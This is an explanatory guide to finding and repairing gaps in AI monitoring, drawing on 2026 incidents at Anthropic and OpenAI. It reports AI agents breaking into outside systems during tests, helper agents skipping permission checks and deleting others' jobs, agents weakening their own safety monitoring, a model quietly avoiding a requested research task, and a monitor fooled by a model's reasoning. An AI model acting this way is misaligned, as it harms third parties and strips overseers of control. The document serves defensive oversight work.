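A volume alarm also needs a normal level to compare against. The Next Web reports that the setting that kept Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers from blocking anything on its contractor platforms also turned off flag recording. The gap began when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, so the number of recorded flags from those platforms had always been zero, and an alarm triggered by a drop would not have gone off.

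### Comparing counts

An engineer can find a gap that has existed from the start by comparing the server's count of the requests it handled with the monitor's count of the requests it received.

Suppose the complaints agent sends its model about ten requests per conversation, so the server handles 100,000 requests in a month. The monitor receives 92,000. The logging software might be dropping about one record in twelve at random, or one kind of request might never arrive. To find out, the engineer splits both counts by hour, then by software version, then by route, which is the path a request takes through the company's servers. Every hour and every version has lost about 8 per cent, so a crash or a faulty update is an unlikely cause. The split by route gives the answer:

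| Route | Requests the server handled | Requests the monitor received | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website chat | 64,000 | 64,000 | 0 |
| Mobile app | 28,000 | 28,000 | 0 |
| Photographs of damaged goods | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 92,000 | 8,000 |

When customers began to send photographs, the logging software rejected them because the files were too large. An engineer gave the photographs a separate route to keep the service working, meant to add logging later and forgot. The monitor therefore covers 92 per cent of requests but none of the photographs, and a customer who wants a refund for an undamaged table is quite likely to send a fake photograph.

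The two counts have to come from separate sources. If the dashboard takes both from the log, both will be 92,000. The supplier's bill provides a third count, produced outside the retailer. Matching the requests' identification numbers is also safer than matching totals, because 3,000 duplicate records would cancel out 3,000 missing ones in the total. The engineer should wait an hour or two before comparing, so that late records can arrive.

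The gap is still detectable when the monitor reads only a sample of requests. If it reads a random tenth, it should receive about 10,000, give or take 200. Without the photographs it would receive about 9,200, a shortfall far too large to be due to chance.

The same method finds flags that nobody acted on. If the monitor raised 278 flags last month and reviewers recorded decisions on 240, the other 38 are either waiting for review or lost. Flags that an automatic filter discarded need to be counted separately. At Anthropic, such a filter discarded the first monitor's flags on the two mass deletions of computing jobs.

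### Reviewing settings after every change

Many gaps begin with a wrong setting. Anthropic's August report, as quoted by thezvi, describes filters that failed to keep certain transcripts out of training data because their settings were wrong, and nobody noticed for several model generations. These filters worked on training data, not on a deployed system, but a monitor can fail in the same way because software that finds nothing to remove or flag usually produces no error.

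A configuration review compares the settings in force with an approved list. For the complaints agent, the list should cover:

- the routes that send records to the monitor
- the sampling rate
- users or systems that are exempt
- the versions of the monitor and the refund policy
- the address that receives alerts.

A script can make the comparison after every software release, so an engineer only has to read the differences. Each exemption should have an owner and an end date, because people rarely come back to remove exemptions.

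Where possible, the script should test the system itself rather than read a description of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions for each test stated that the model had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open. Trying to load an outside website before each run would probably have revealed the fault in seconds. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

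Reviewing only what has changed will miss old settings that have become dangerous. According to rud.is, unmonitored helper agents at Anthropic started without permission checks because of legacy instructions that nobody had revisited. About once a year, someone should read the whole list of settings, including unchanged ones.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test can check every step from the log to the reviewer's decision. The retailer could take the trace of last spring's refund to a thief's card, change the names and amounts, and insert it into the records the offline monitor reads. A hidden code lets the tester find the trace afterwards and leave it out of the monthly figures. The tester notes whether the monitor flagged the trace, whether the second stage kept it, what the reviewer decided and how long each step took. Reviewers know that some cases are tests but not which ones.

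Testing a blocking monitor requires a live request, so she uses a dummy order and a card that the payment company will refuse whether or not the monitor blocks the request.

A test that checks only whether the first stage flags a transcript can be misleading. The newer version of Anthropic's first-stage monitor flagged all five transcripts from the company's seeded test, but the second stage kept only four.

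Five cases are enough to show that the parts of the pipeline were connected and working that day, which is useful because many gaps occur when a part gets disconnected. But a test this small can easily miss a decline. Suppose a later change to the filters cut the true share of bad transcripts that get through from 80 to 50 per cent. A repeat of the test with five transcripts would still surface at least four of them 19 per cent of the time, and the team would think nothing had changed.

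A team needs 29 seeds without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of bad transcripts get through. At five seeds a week, this takes six weeks, and the team must start again if the filters change during that time. A small organisation probably can't sustain this for every monitor. It could instead run one seed a week per monitor to check that everything is connected, and save the larger test for major changes.

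The seeds also have to vary, because 29 versions of the stolen-card refund would test only one kind of fraud. When the supplier replaces the agent's model, staff should make new seeds from the new model's output. AISI finds that newer systems are becoming harder to monitor, so the old seeds may be too easy to catch.

### Reading what nobody flagged

Seeds test for problems that somebody has already thought of. To find the others, people have to read a random sample of the conversations that no monitor flagged.

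Reading unflagged conversations at random is a poor way to measure rare misses, but it works well for finding common problems that are missing from the list of risks. The retailer's monitor leaves 9,722 conversations a month unflagged, and 20 of them contain an improper promise. If staff read 200 at random, they have only a 34 per cent chance of finding any of these. If the agent had also begun to sneer at customers who make spelling mistakes, in 3 per cent of conversations, and no monitor checked for this, the same 200 conversations would contain about six examples.

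Staff can find more of the rare misses by reading conversations that the monitor nearly flagged. If half of the 20 misses are among the 500 unflagged conversations with the highest scores, staff who read 200 of those 500 will find about four. They should still read the random sample as well, because the monitor may give its lowest scores to conversations with kinds of harm it doesn't detect at all.

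Readers also need a broad question to ask of each conversation, such as whether a sensible manager would be unhappy with it. They can use the six categories that Rao and colleagues set out for NIST to decide what to look for. If the retailer monitors security and compliance but not human factors, readers should look especially at whether customers understood the answers.

Anthropic researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand to check the monitoring of training runs and the scoring of automated behaviour tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by text search or in other ways that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses. This is reassuring about common failures, but Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts they read, so readers can't work out how rare a failure would have to be to escape notice.

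Manual reading can also reveal behaviour that is easy to overlook because it causes no visible failure. In a case thezvi describes, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones. Staff discovered this three days later, when they read through the notebook by hand.

### Searching old records again

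If the retailer has kept its traces, it can search them again when it gets a better monitor. An engineer runs the new monitor over the last three months and compares its flags with the old monitor's. Conversations that only the new monitor flags may contain harm that the retailer missed. Those that only the old one flags are also worth reading, because they may include harm that the retailer would stop catching if it switched. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts in 2026 shows that this is possible at a large scale.

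Searching monitoring records can't reveal actions that were never recorded. Anthropic believes that a helper agent that deleted other people's computing jobs was trying to delete only its own. According to rud.is, the company acknowledges it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record of what the agent did.

Incident replay is a narrower version of the same idea. Staff run the transcript of a confirmed incident through their current monitors to see which would have caught it. Anthropic did this for three of the four security-test incidents. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

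| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers against misuse by customers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Blocking classifier from Anthropic's coding product | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| New offline monitor | Missed; flagged about 1% of actions | Caught; flagged about 50% | Caught |

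The live blocking monitors did best, and Anthropic reports that they catch the behaviour reliably. However, Anthropic built them after the incidents to detect this kind of behaviour, so the replay is better evidence that they close a known gap than that they would close a different one.

The misuse classifiers triggered near the start of each transcript, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, which means they would have stopped a harmless exercise as well. When Anthropic tested them on the models' actions alone, the classifiers still flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each transcript. They seem to detect the harm, but they flag so much in security tests that Anthropic doesn't use them there.

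The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. However, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model's reasoning identified the harm, and it flagged nothing when given the actions and results alone. It is therefore sensible to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to count a flag from either run. Anthropic plans to make its offline monitoring more robust to reasoning like that in the Mythos 5 incident, and has added a classifier for similar incidents.

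Three incidents are too few to estimate recall, and a replay can't show what an agent would have done after a monitor blocked its first attempt. But replay takes little work and uses cases of real harm instead of invented examples. The retailer should keep a record of every confirmed incident and replay them all whenever it changes a monitor.

### Outside review

People who build a monitoring system tend to check the parts they worried about while building it, and an outsider may worry about different parts. According to Anthropic, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's offline monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The company says it has since fixed some of them, and that none was as severe as those it already knew about.

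Counting how many of an outsider's findings are new helps estimate what share of the gaps staff already know about. Suppose a reviewer finds eight gaps in the retailer's monitoring, and staff had already listed six of them. By the same reasoning as with two lists of systems, staff probably know of about three-quarters of the gaps that this sort of review can find.

Even preparing for a review can reveal gaps in monitoring. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained the fourth incident.

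What a reviewer can find depends heavily on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own internal report. A review like this can find a weak argument but not a route that is missing from the monitor's records. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) drew on three weeks of access to code, monitor settings and staff, and focused partly on estimating what share of agent activity OpenAI monitored. For its investigation of the four incidents, METR has an initial eight weeks, transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and interviews in which Anthropic's employees may share confidential information.

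Companies usually keep some control over what reviewers publish. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did neither, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the speed of research, not monitoring. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

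Anthropic also leaves the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of its public reports, so that they don't end up in search results or in the training data of later models. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but it means readers can't check how much traffic a weakness affects or whether anyone has fixed it. Some outside reviewers receive the full text and can comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. At little risk, a company could also publish how many weaknesses it knows of, how long each has been open and what share of traffic each affects, without describing how any of them works.

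Anthropic has also tried using its own model as a reviewer. It gave Claude access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the August report left out or redacted too much. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and included the criticism that Anthropic had completely redacted one informative incident when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. Such a check is quick and can cover a lot of material, but a company's own model is not independent of the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

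The retailer is unlikely to attract a specialist evaluator, but its parent group could lend someone from another subsidiary for two days. She could pick ten AI systems from the suppliers' bills instead of the inventory, ask each system's owner for the date and result of the last seeded test, and run one seeded test of her own without telling the monitoring team.

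## Repairing gaps in monitoring, with cases from 2026

The retailer's engineer has found that photographs of damaged goods never reach the monitor. Adding the missing logging might take an afternoon, but the complaints agent has been deciding refunds on unmonitored photographs for months and may have approved fraudulent claims and rejected valid ones. A full repair includes finding out what happened during the gap and ensuring that the same fault can't return unnoticed.

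### The steps of a repair

| Step | What the retailer does about the photographs |
|---|---|
| Contain the gap | Holds every refund that relies on a photograph until a person approves it |
| Establish when it began | Compares request counts for earlier months and finds the release that created the separate route |
| Search stored records for harm | Checks the photographs and refunds from the months of the gap |
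| Fix the cause | Adds the logging, and blocks any future release that creates a route without it |
| Test the fix | Sends a fake photograph by the same route and compares the counts next day |
| Look for similar gaps | Checks other large files, such as voice messages and scanned receipts |
| Correct earlier statements | Amends past reports that gave the agent full coverage |
| Notify | Informs affected customers, managers and, where the law requires it, the authorities |

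To limit the harm from a gap, the retailer can pause the system, restrict what it may do, or have a person review its actions. Human review is enough for refunds that rely on a photograph, because there are only about 60 a month. If the agent might be sending thousands of wrong payments, the retailer should pause all of the agent's payments.

The start date determines how far back to search. Suppose the two request counts first differ in March, eight months ago. The monitor's log doesn't contain the photographs, because they never reached the monitor, but the complaints software stores each photograph with its order for six months. Staff can check the about 360 refunds from those six months in 30 hours, at five minutes each. They can't check the first two months, and the retailer should say so when it reports the result.

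*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what records developers and deployers should keep for investigators. An organisation has to decide which records to keep before an incident happens, because it can't later provide records that its system never made.

The steps overlap in practice. If customers' addresses have leaked, the retailer should warn those customers the same day, without waiting to find out when the gap began. A legal reporting deadline may also pass before the search is complete.

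### Anthropic's contractor platforms

Anthropic has outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. In May 2025 it first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the contractors' platforms. During those eleven months, about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models there, according to The Next Web. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations.

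The cause was the setting described earlier, which turned off the blocking and recording of flags. Anthropic had meant the setting only for internal use. Outside vendors screened the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of those vendors could not have kept out a would-be weapons maker.

Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could search them for harm. Staff had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people sent during the gap, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the developer can prevent them. Staff then reviewed the other 62 themselves, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. None of these clearly showed worrying misuse, though a handful covered knowledge with both harmful and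 legitimate uses.

The result for the 62 is fairly reassuring, but the red-teaming transcripts needed more attention. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's questions would have looked much like the other red-teamers' questions. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them. One person might have been able to read the other 348 in a week or two.

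Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. As rud.is summarises the reasoning, serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi doubts this, because someone stuck at one point might need only one answer. That is a fair objection to relying on length, but the search also covered short conversations.

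Anthropic also revisited its February risk report, which had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now rates the risk at that time as low. It also concluded that other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought. This inference is sensible, because the checks that missed this setting for eleven months could have missed others.

Neither The Next Web nor rud.is mentions a test of the repaired setting. A good test would send a forbidden request from an ordinary contractor account every week, then check that the classifier blocks it and that the flag reaches a reviewer, since the original fault affected both blocking and review.

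In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover another problem with the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which they could access without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. But the route had been open for several weeks, so staff had to check the logs to see what the contractors had done before the tip.

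### Security tests with an open internet connection

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic then began checking its own security tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, and began contacting the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

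A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open. In one incident, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, the harmful software that Mythos 5 published stayed in a public code library for about an hour, until the library's own security systems removed it. Anthropic learned of the software only from the July review.

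The containment was quick, but the search took three attempts:

| Search | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs in which staff believed a model could have reached the internet | Three incidents |
| August | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| Later | About 481 million transcripts from tests, training and helper agents | The same four, and no others as severe |

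Anthropic explains that it relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The July search covered only runs in which staff believed that a model could have had internet access. Mistaken beliefs about internet access had caused the incidents, so staff beliefs were a risky basis for deciding where to look. The fourth incident showed that the earliest known case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, instead of the three that Anthropic had first reported.

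The largest search, described earlier, did not make that assumption. It covered training environments, the logs of helper agents and tests unrelated to security, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. It provides much better evidence than the July search did, though it could have missed less severe incidents. It also relied on what the transcripts contained, so network logs would be a useful separate check because they record connections whether or not the transcript mentions them.

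Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected those network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, Casar (2026) noted that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, but there were others.

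Casar is right about what prompted the review. Anthropic calls it "proactive", which is accurate in that no victim had complained, but it also says it was responding to OpenAI's disclosure. Casar's stronger point is harder to settle, because Anthropic did review a sample of test transcripts after the event and might eventually have found an incident. However, it had found none in the seven months after the first one, and it has since acknowledged that its earlier security work overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies.

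Besides closing the connection, the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, until it had added the live monitoring described earlier. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some of them were still waiting for a manual review or a newer classifier.

Staff ran monitors over recent internal tests to look for similar gaps. They found several faulty configurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. Outside testers now have to commit to a list of practices. For example, they should confirm that each exercise has a solution, since agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline. They should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," instead of stating that there is no internet access. The instruction still applies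 if someone has left the connection open, which would make the statement false.

The replay of three incidents described earlier is good evidence that the new live monitors close this gap. METR's investigation could provide an independent check.

### Agents that left no record

The third case is smaller but harder to investigate. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started helper agents that skipped permission checks, and the monitors didn't cover those helpers either. One helper deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff noticed the problem because the jobs were missing.

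The deletion shows when the gap was discovered, but an investigator would need other evidence to establish when it began, such as the date the employee first ran agents on the cluster or the date someone wrote the old instructions.

The search for harm was limited because, without a monitoring record, Anthropic can't confirm that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. The company was better able to investigate the two mass deletions it described in April because those agents had left transcripts.

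The repair depends on whether the agent knew the jobs belonged to other people. If it mistook them for its own, tighter permissions may be enough. If it knew, Anthropic would also need to find out whether the same model does such things elsewhere. When nobody can tell which happened, it is sensible to prepare for the worse possibility, that the agent knew.

Staff can still look for other damage in the cluster's own records, such as those showing which files changed and which machines sent data out. This matters because a helper could have copied a file without interrupting anyone's work, which would be harder to notice than a mass deletion.

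According to rud.is, Anthropic believes the blocking controls it now has would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping the permission checks. A direct test would be stronger evidence. Someone could start a harmless helper on the cluster with the old instructions and see whether the controls stop it.

The wider gap remained in mid-July, when offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Anthropic extended that monitoring in August and was also building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These repairs are more important than removing one set of old instructions, which leaves the next mistake just as hard to investigate. As thezvi observes, any particular mistake of this kind is unlikely, but one of them is bound to happen. Blocking unlogged agents from running on a cluster would at least preserve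 the evidence when it does.

### OpenAI's tests and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and in a large majority of its internal coding agents. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these monitors did not run on the security tests that led to the break-in.

In late May, an internal team observed an agent with forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of this warning. Their staff removed exposed credentials, closed one known route and rebuilt the affected service. The tests then resumed. By 8 July agents had internet access again, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

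The July repair fixed the outage but left the full cause unknown, and nobody extended monitoring to the tests before restarting them. OpenAI's security systems raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over.

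OpenAI later tested its current monitors on records of the incident. It concluded that they would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, staff had improved the monitors' recall for this type of behaviour with hindsight. The result supports extending the monitors to security tests, but is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different kind of incident.

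OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is valuable because staff must now pause when they are uncertain, whereas in early July the tests restarted while the cause was still uncertain. OpenAI could check the rule by sending the team a seeded alert at three in the morning and timing how long they take to pause the activity.

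Monitors also need protection from the systems they watch. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

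Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The three months between the break-in and the prime minister's office learning of it divide into three delays:

| Delay | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Until OpenAI's security team documented the break-in | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
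| Until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Until the prime minister's office learned of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The longest delay came from a lack of monitoring at the time. OpenAI found the break-in later, by reviewing records of billions of test and training runs. Without those records, it might never have found the break-in.

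The middle delay is harder to defend. A company may need time to confirm which system its agent entered and what the agent took, but the agency could have closed the hole in its portal while OpenAI was still investigating. For comparison, the EU allows at most 15 days to report a serious incident with a high-risk system, though that rule did not apply here.

The government caused part of the last delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Its staff then spent several days confirming the fault. But OpenAI's choice of inbox probably lengthened the delay. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, which a busy reader could mistake for a routine bug report. A phone call telling the agency's head of security that an OpenAI agent had broken in would have been harder to overlook.

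*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's anger at the delay. The known harm was limited. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", and OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. However, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. An organisation that receives such a notice should therefore ask what the agent did in the named system and which other systems it tried.

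The problem extended beyond Australia. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

### Correcting earlier risk statements

A newly discovered gap can make an old report wrong as well as the current one. Raising this year's risk rating isn't enough, because readers may still rely on last year's.

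Anthropic's August report contains both kinds of change. It corrects the weapons rating for February. Anthropic also raised its current rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing the recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic adds that its arguments probably still support "very low" and that it raised the rating because it was less certain. thezvi is inclined to call the risk medium. These ratings have no strict definitions, so the change shows which way Anthropic's view moved but not how far.

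Developers also need to correct their explanations of incidents. In July, Anthropic described its security incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly acted on false information. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they called the internet a simulation. After closer study, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the models had acted recklessly. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote.

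Later tests also weakened a more hopeful finding. In July, Anthropic noted that its most recent model had stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When researchers restarted that model from saved points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most runs, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic had already warned in July that three incidents were too few for firm conclusions.

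A correction is most useful when readers can still see the original. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise it. METR published its review of the original alongside one that covered the expected changes, with an appendix on how the two differ. Similarly, if the retailer reported 100 per cent coverage in June and now knows that the photographs were missing, it should print the old figure, the corrected 92 per cent and the reason for the change.

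### Comparing the repairs

| Case | Time before discovery | What brought it to light | Records available for the search | Evidence that the repair works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor platforms | About 11 months | Anthropic's own discovery | Stored conversations, but no flags | No test reported |
| Anthropic's security tests | Up to about 7 months | OpenAI's disclosure, then preparations for METR | Full transcripts | Replay of three incidents |
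| Unlogged agents | Unknown | Deleted jobs | No monitoring record | Anthropic's judgement that new controls would very likely have worked |
| OpenAI's security tests | About 8 weeks, though one team saw signs in May | A security alert | Records of the runs | Replay with improved monitors |
| Medicare portal | Up to about 8 weeks | Retrospective review | Records of the runs | No separate test reported |

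Stored records helped most in repairing these gaps. On the contractor platforms, Anthropic had no flags but had kept the conversations, so a newer model could examine them again. In the security tests, full transcripts let Anthropic widen its search twice and withdraw an overly optimistic conclusion. It could not do either for agents whose activity wasn't logged.

These cases also show why it matters how long records are kept. With a 30-day limit, Anthropic could have searched only the last month of the eleven-month gap, and it would have deleted its records of the January incident long before August. Customers have good reasons to want their conversations deleted sooner, but those reasons apply much less to a developer's own tests, which usually contain no customer's secrets. Developers should therefore keep test transcripts for at least a year.

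The new monitors for security tests at both companies are the best-tested repairs, but each company tested its own repair on incidents it had already studied. The repair for the unlogged agents is the least certain, because nobody has a full record of the incident to replay.

The number of these cases at each company does not show which one monitors worse. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents in a year, searches thoroughly and publishes 30, while another has 200, hardly searches and publishes five. The second would look better on a count of disclosures, although it had five times as many incidents and missed or withheld nearly all of them.

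The companies also differ in what they choose to report. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's reply that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, especially when the behaviour doesn't look like an ordinary security incident. The lack of a standard explains some of the inconsistency, but OpenAI could have contacted the people who ran the wiki without one.

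OpenAI then adopted a disclosure framework, and its first reports under it covered six incidents, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). The number of public incidents therefore rose in September partly because the company had changed its rules. Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly to encourage other developers to check for the same ones. According to The Next Web, no rivals have published anything comparable about their own safeguards, and their silence is not evidence that their monitoring works.

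Response times are a little easier to compare, because the dates of both discovery and notification are known. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations three days after it found its July incidents. OpenAI notified Hugging Face about a day after it connected its agents to the attack, but took at least 29 days to notify the Australian agency. OpenAI's two response times differ far more than the two companies' July response times do, so this measure doesn't rank the companies either. It does show that OpenAI can improve how it notifies organisations when a search uncovers an old break-in that nobody outside the company knows about yet.
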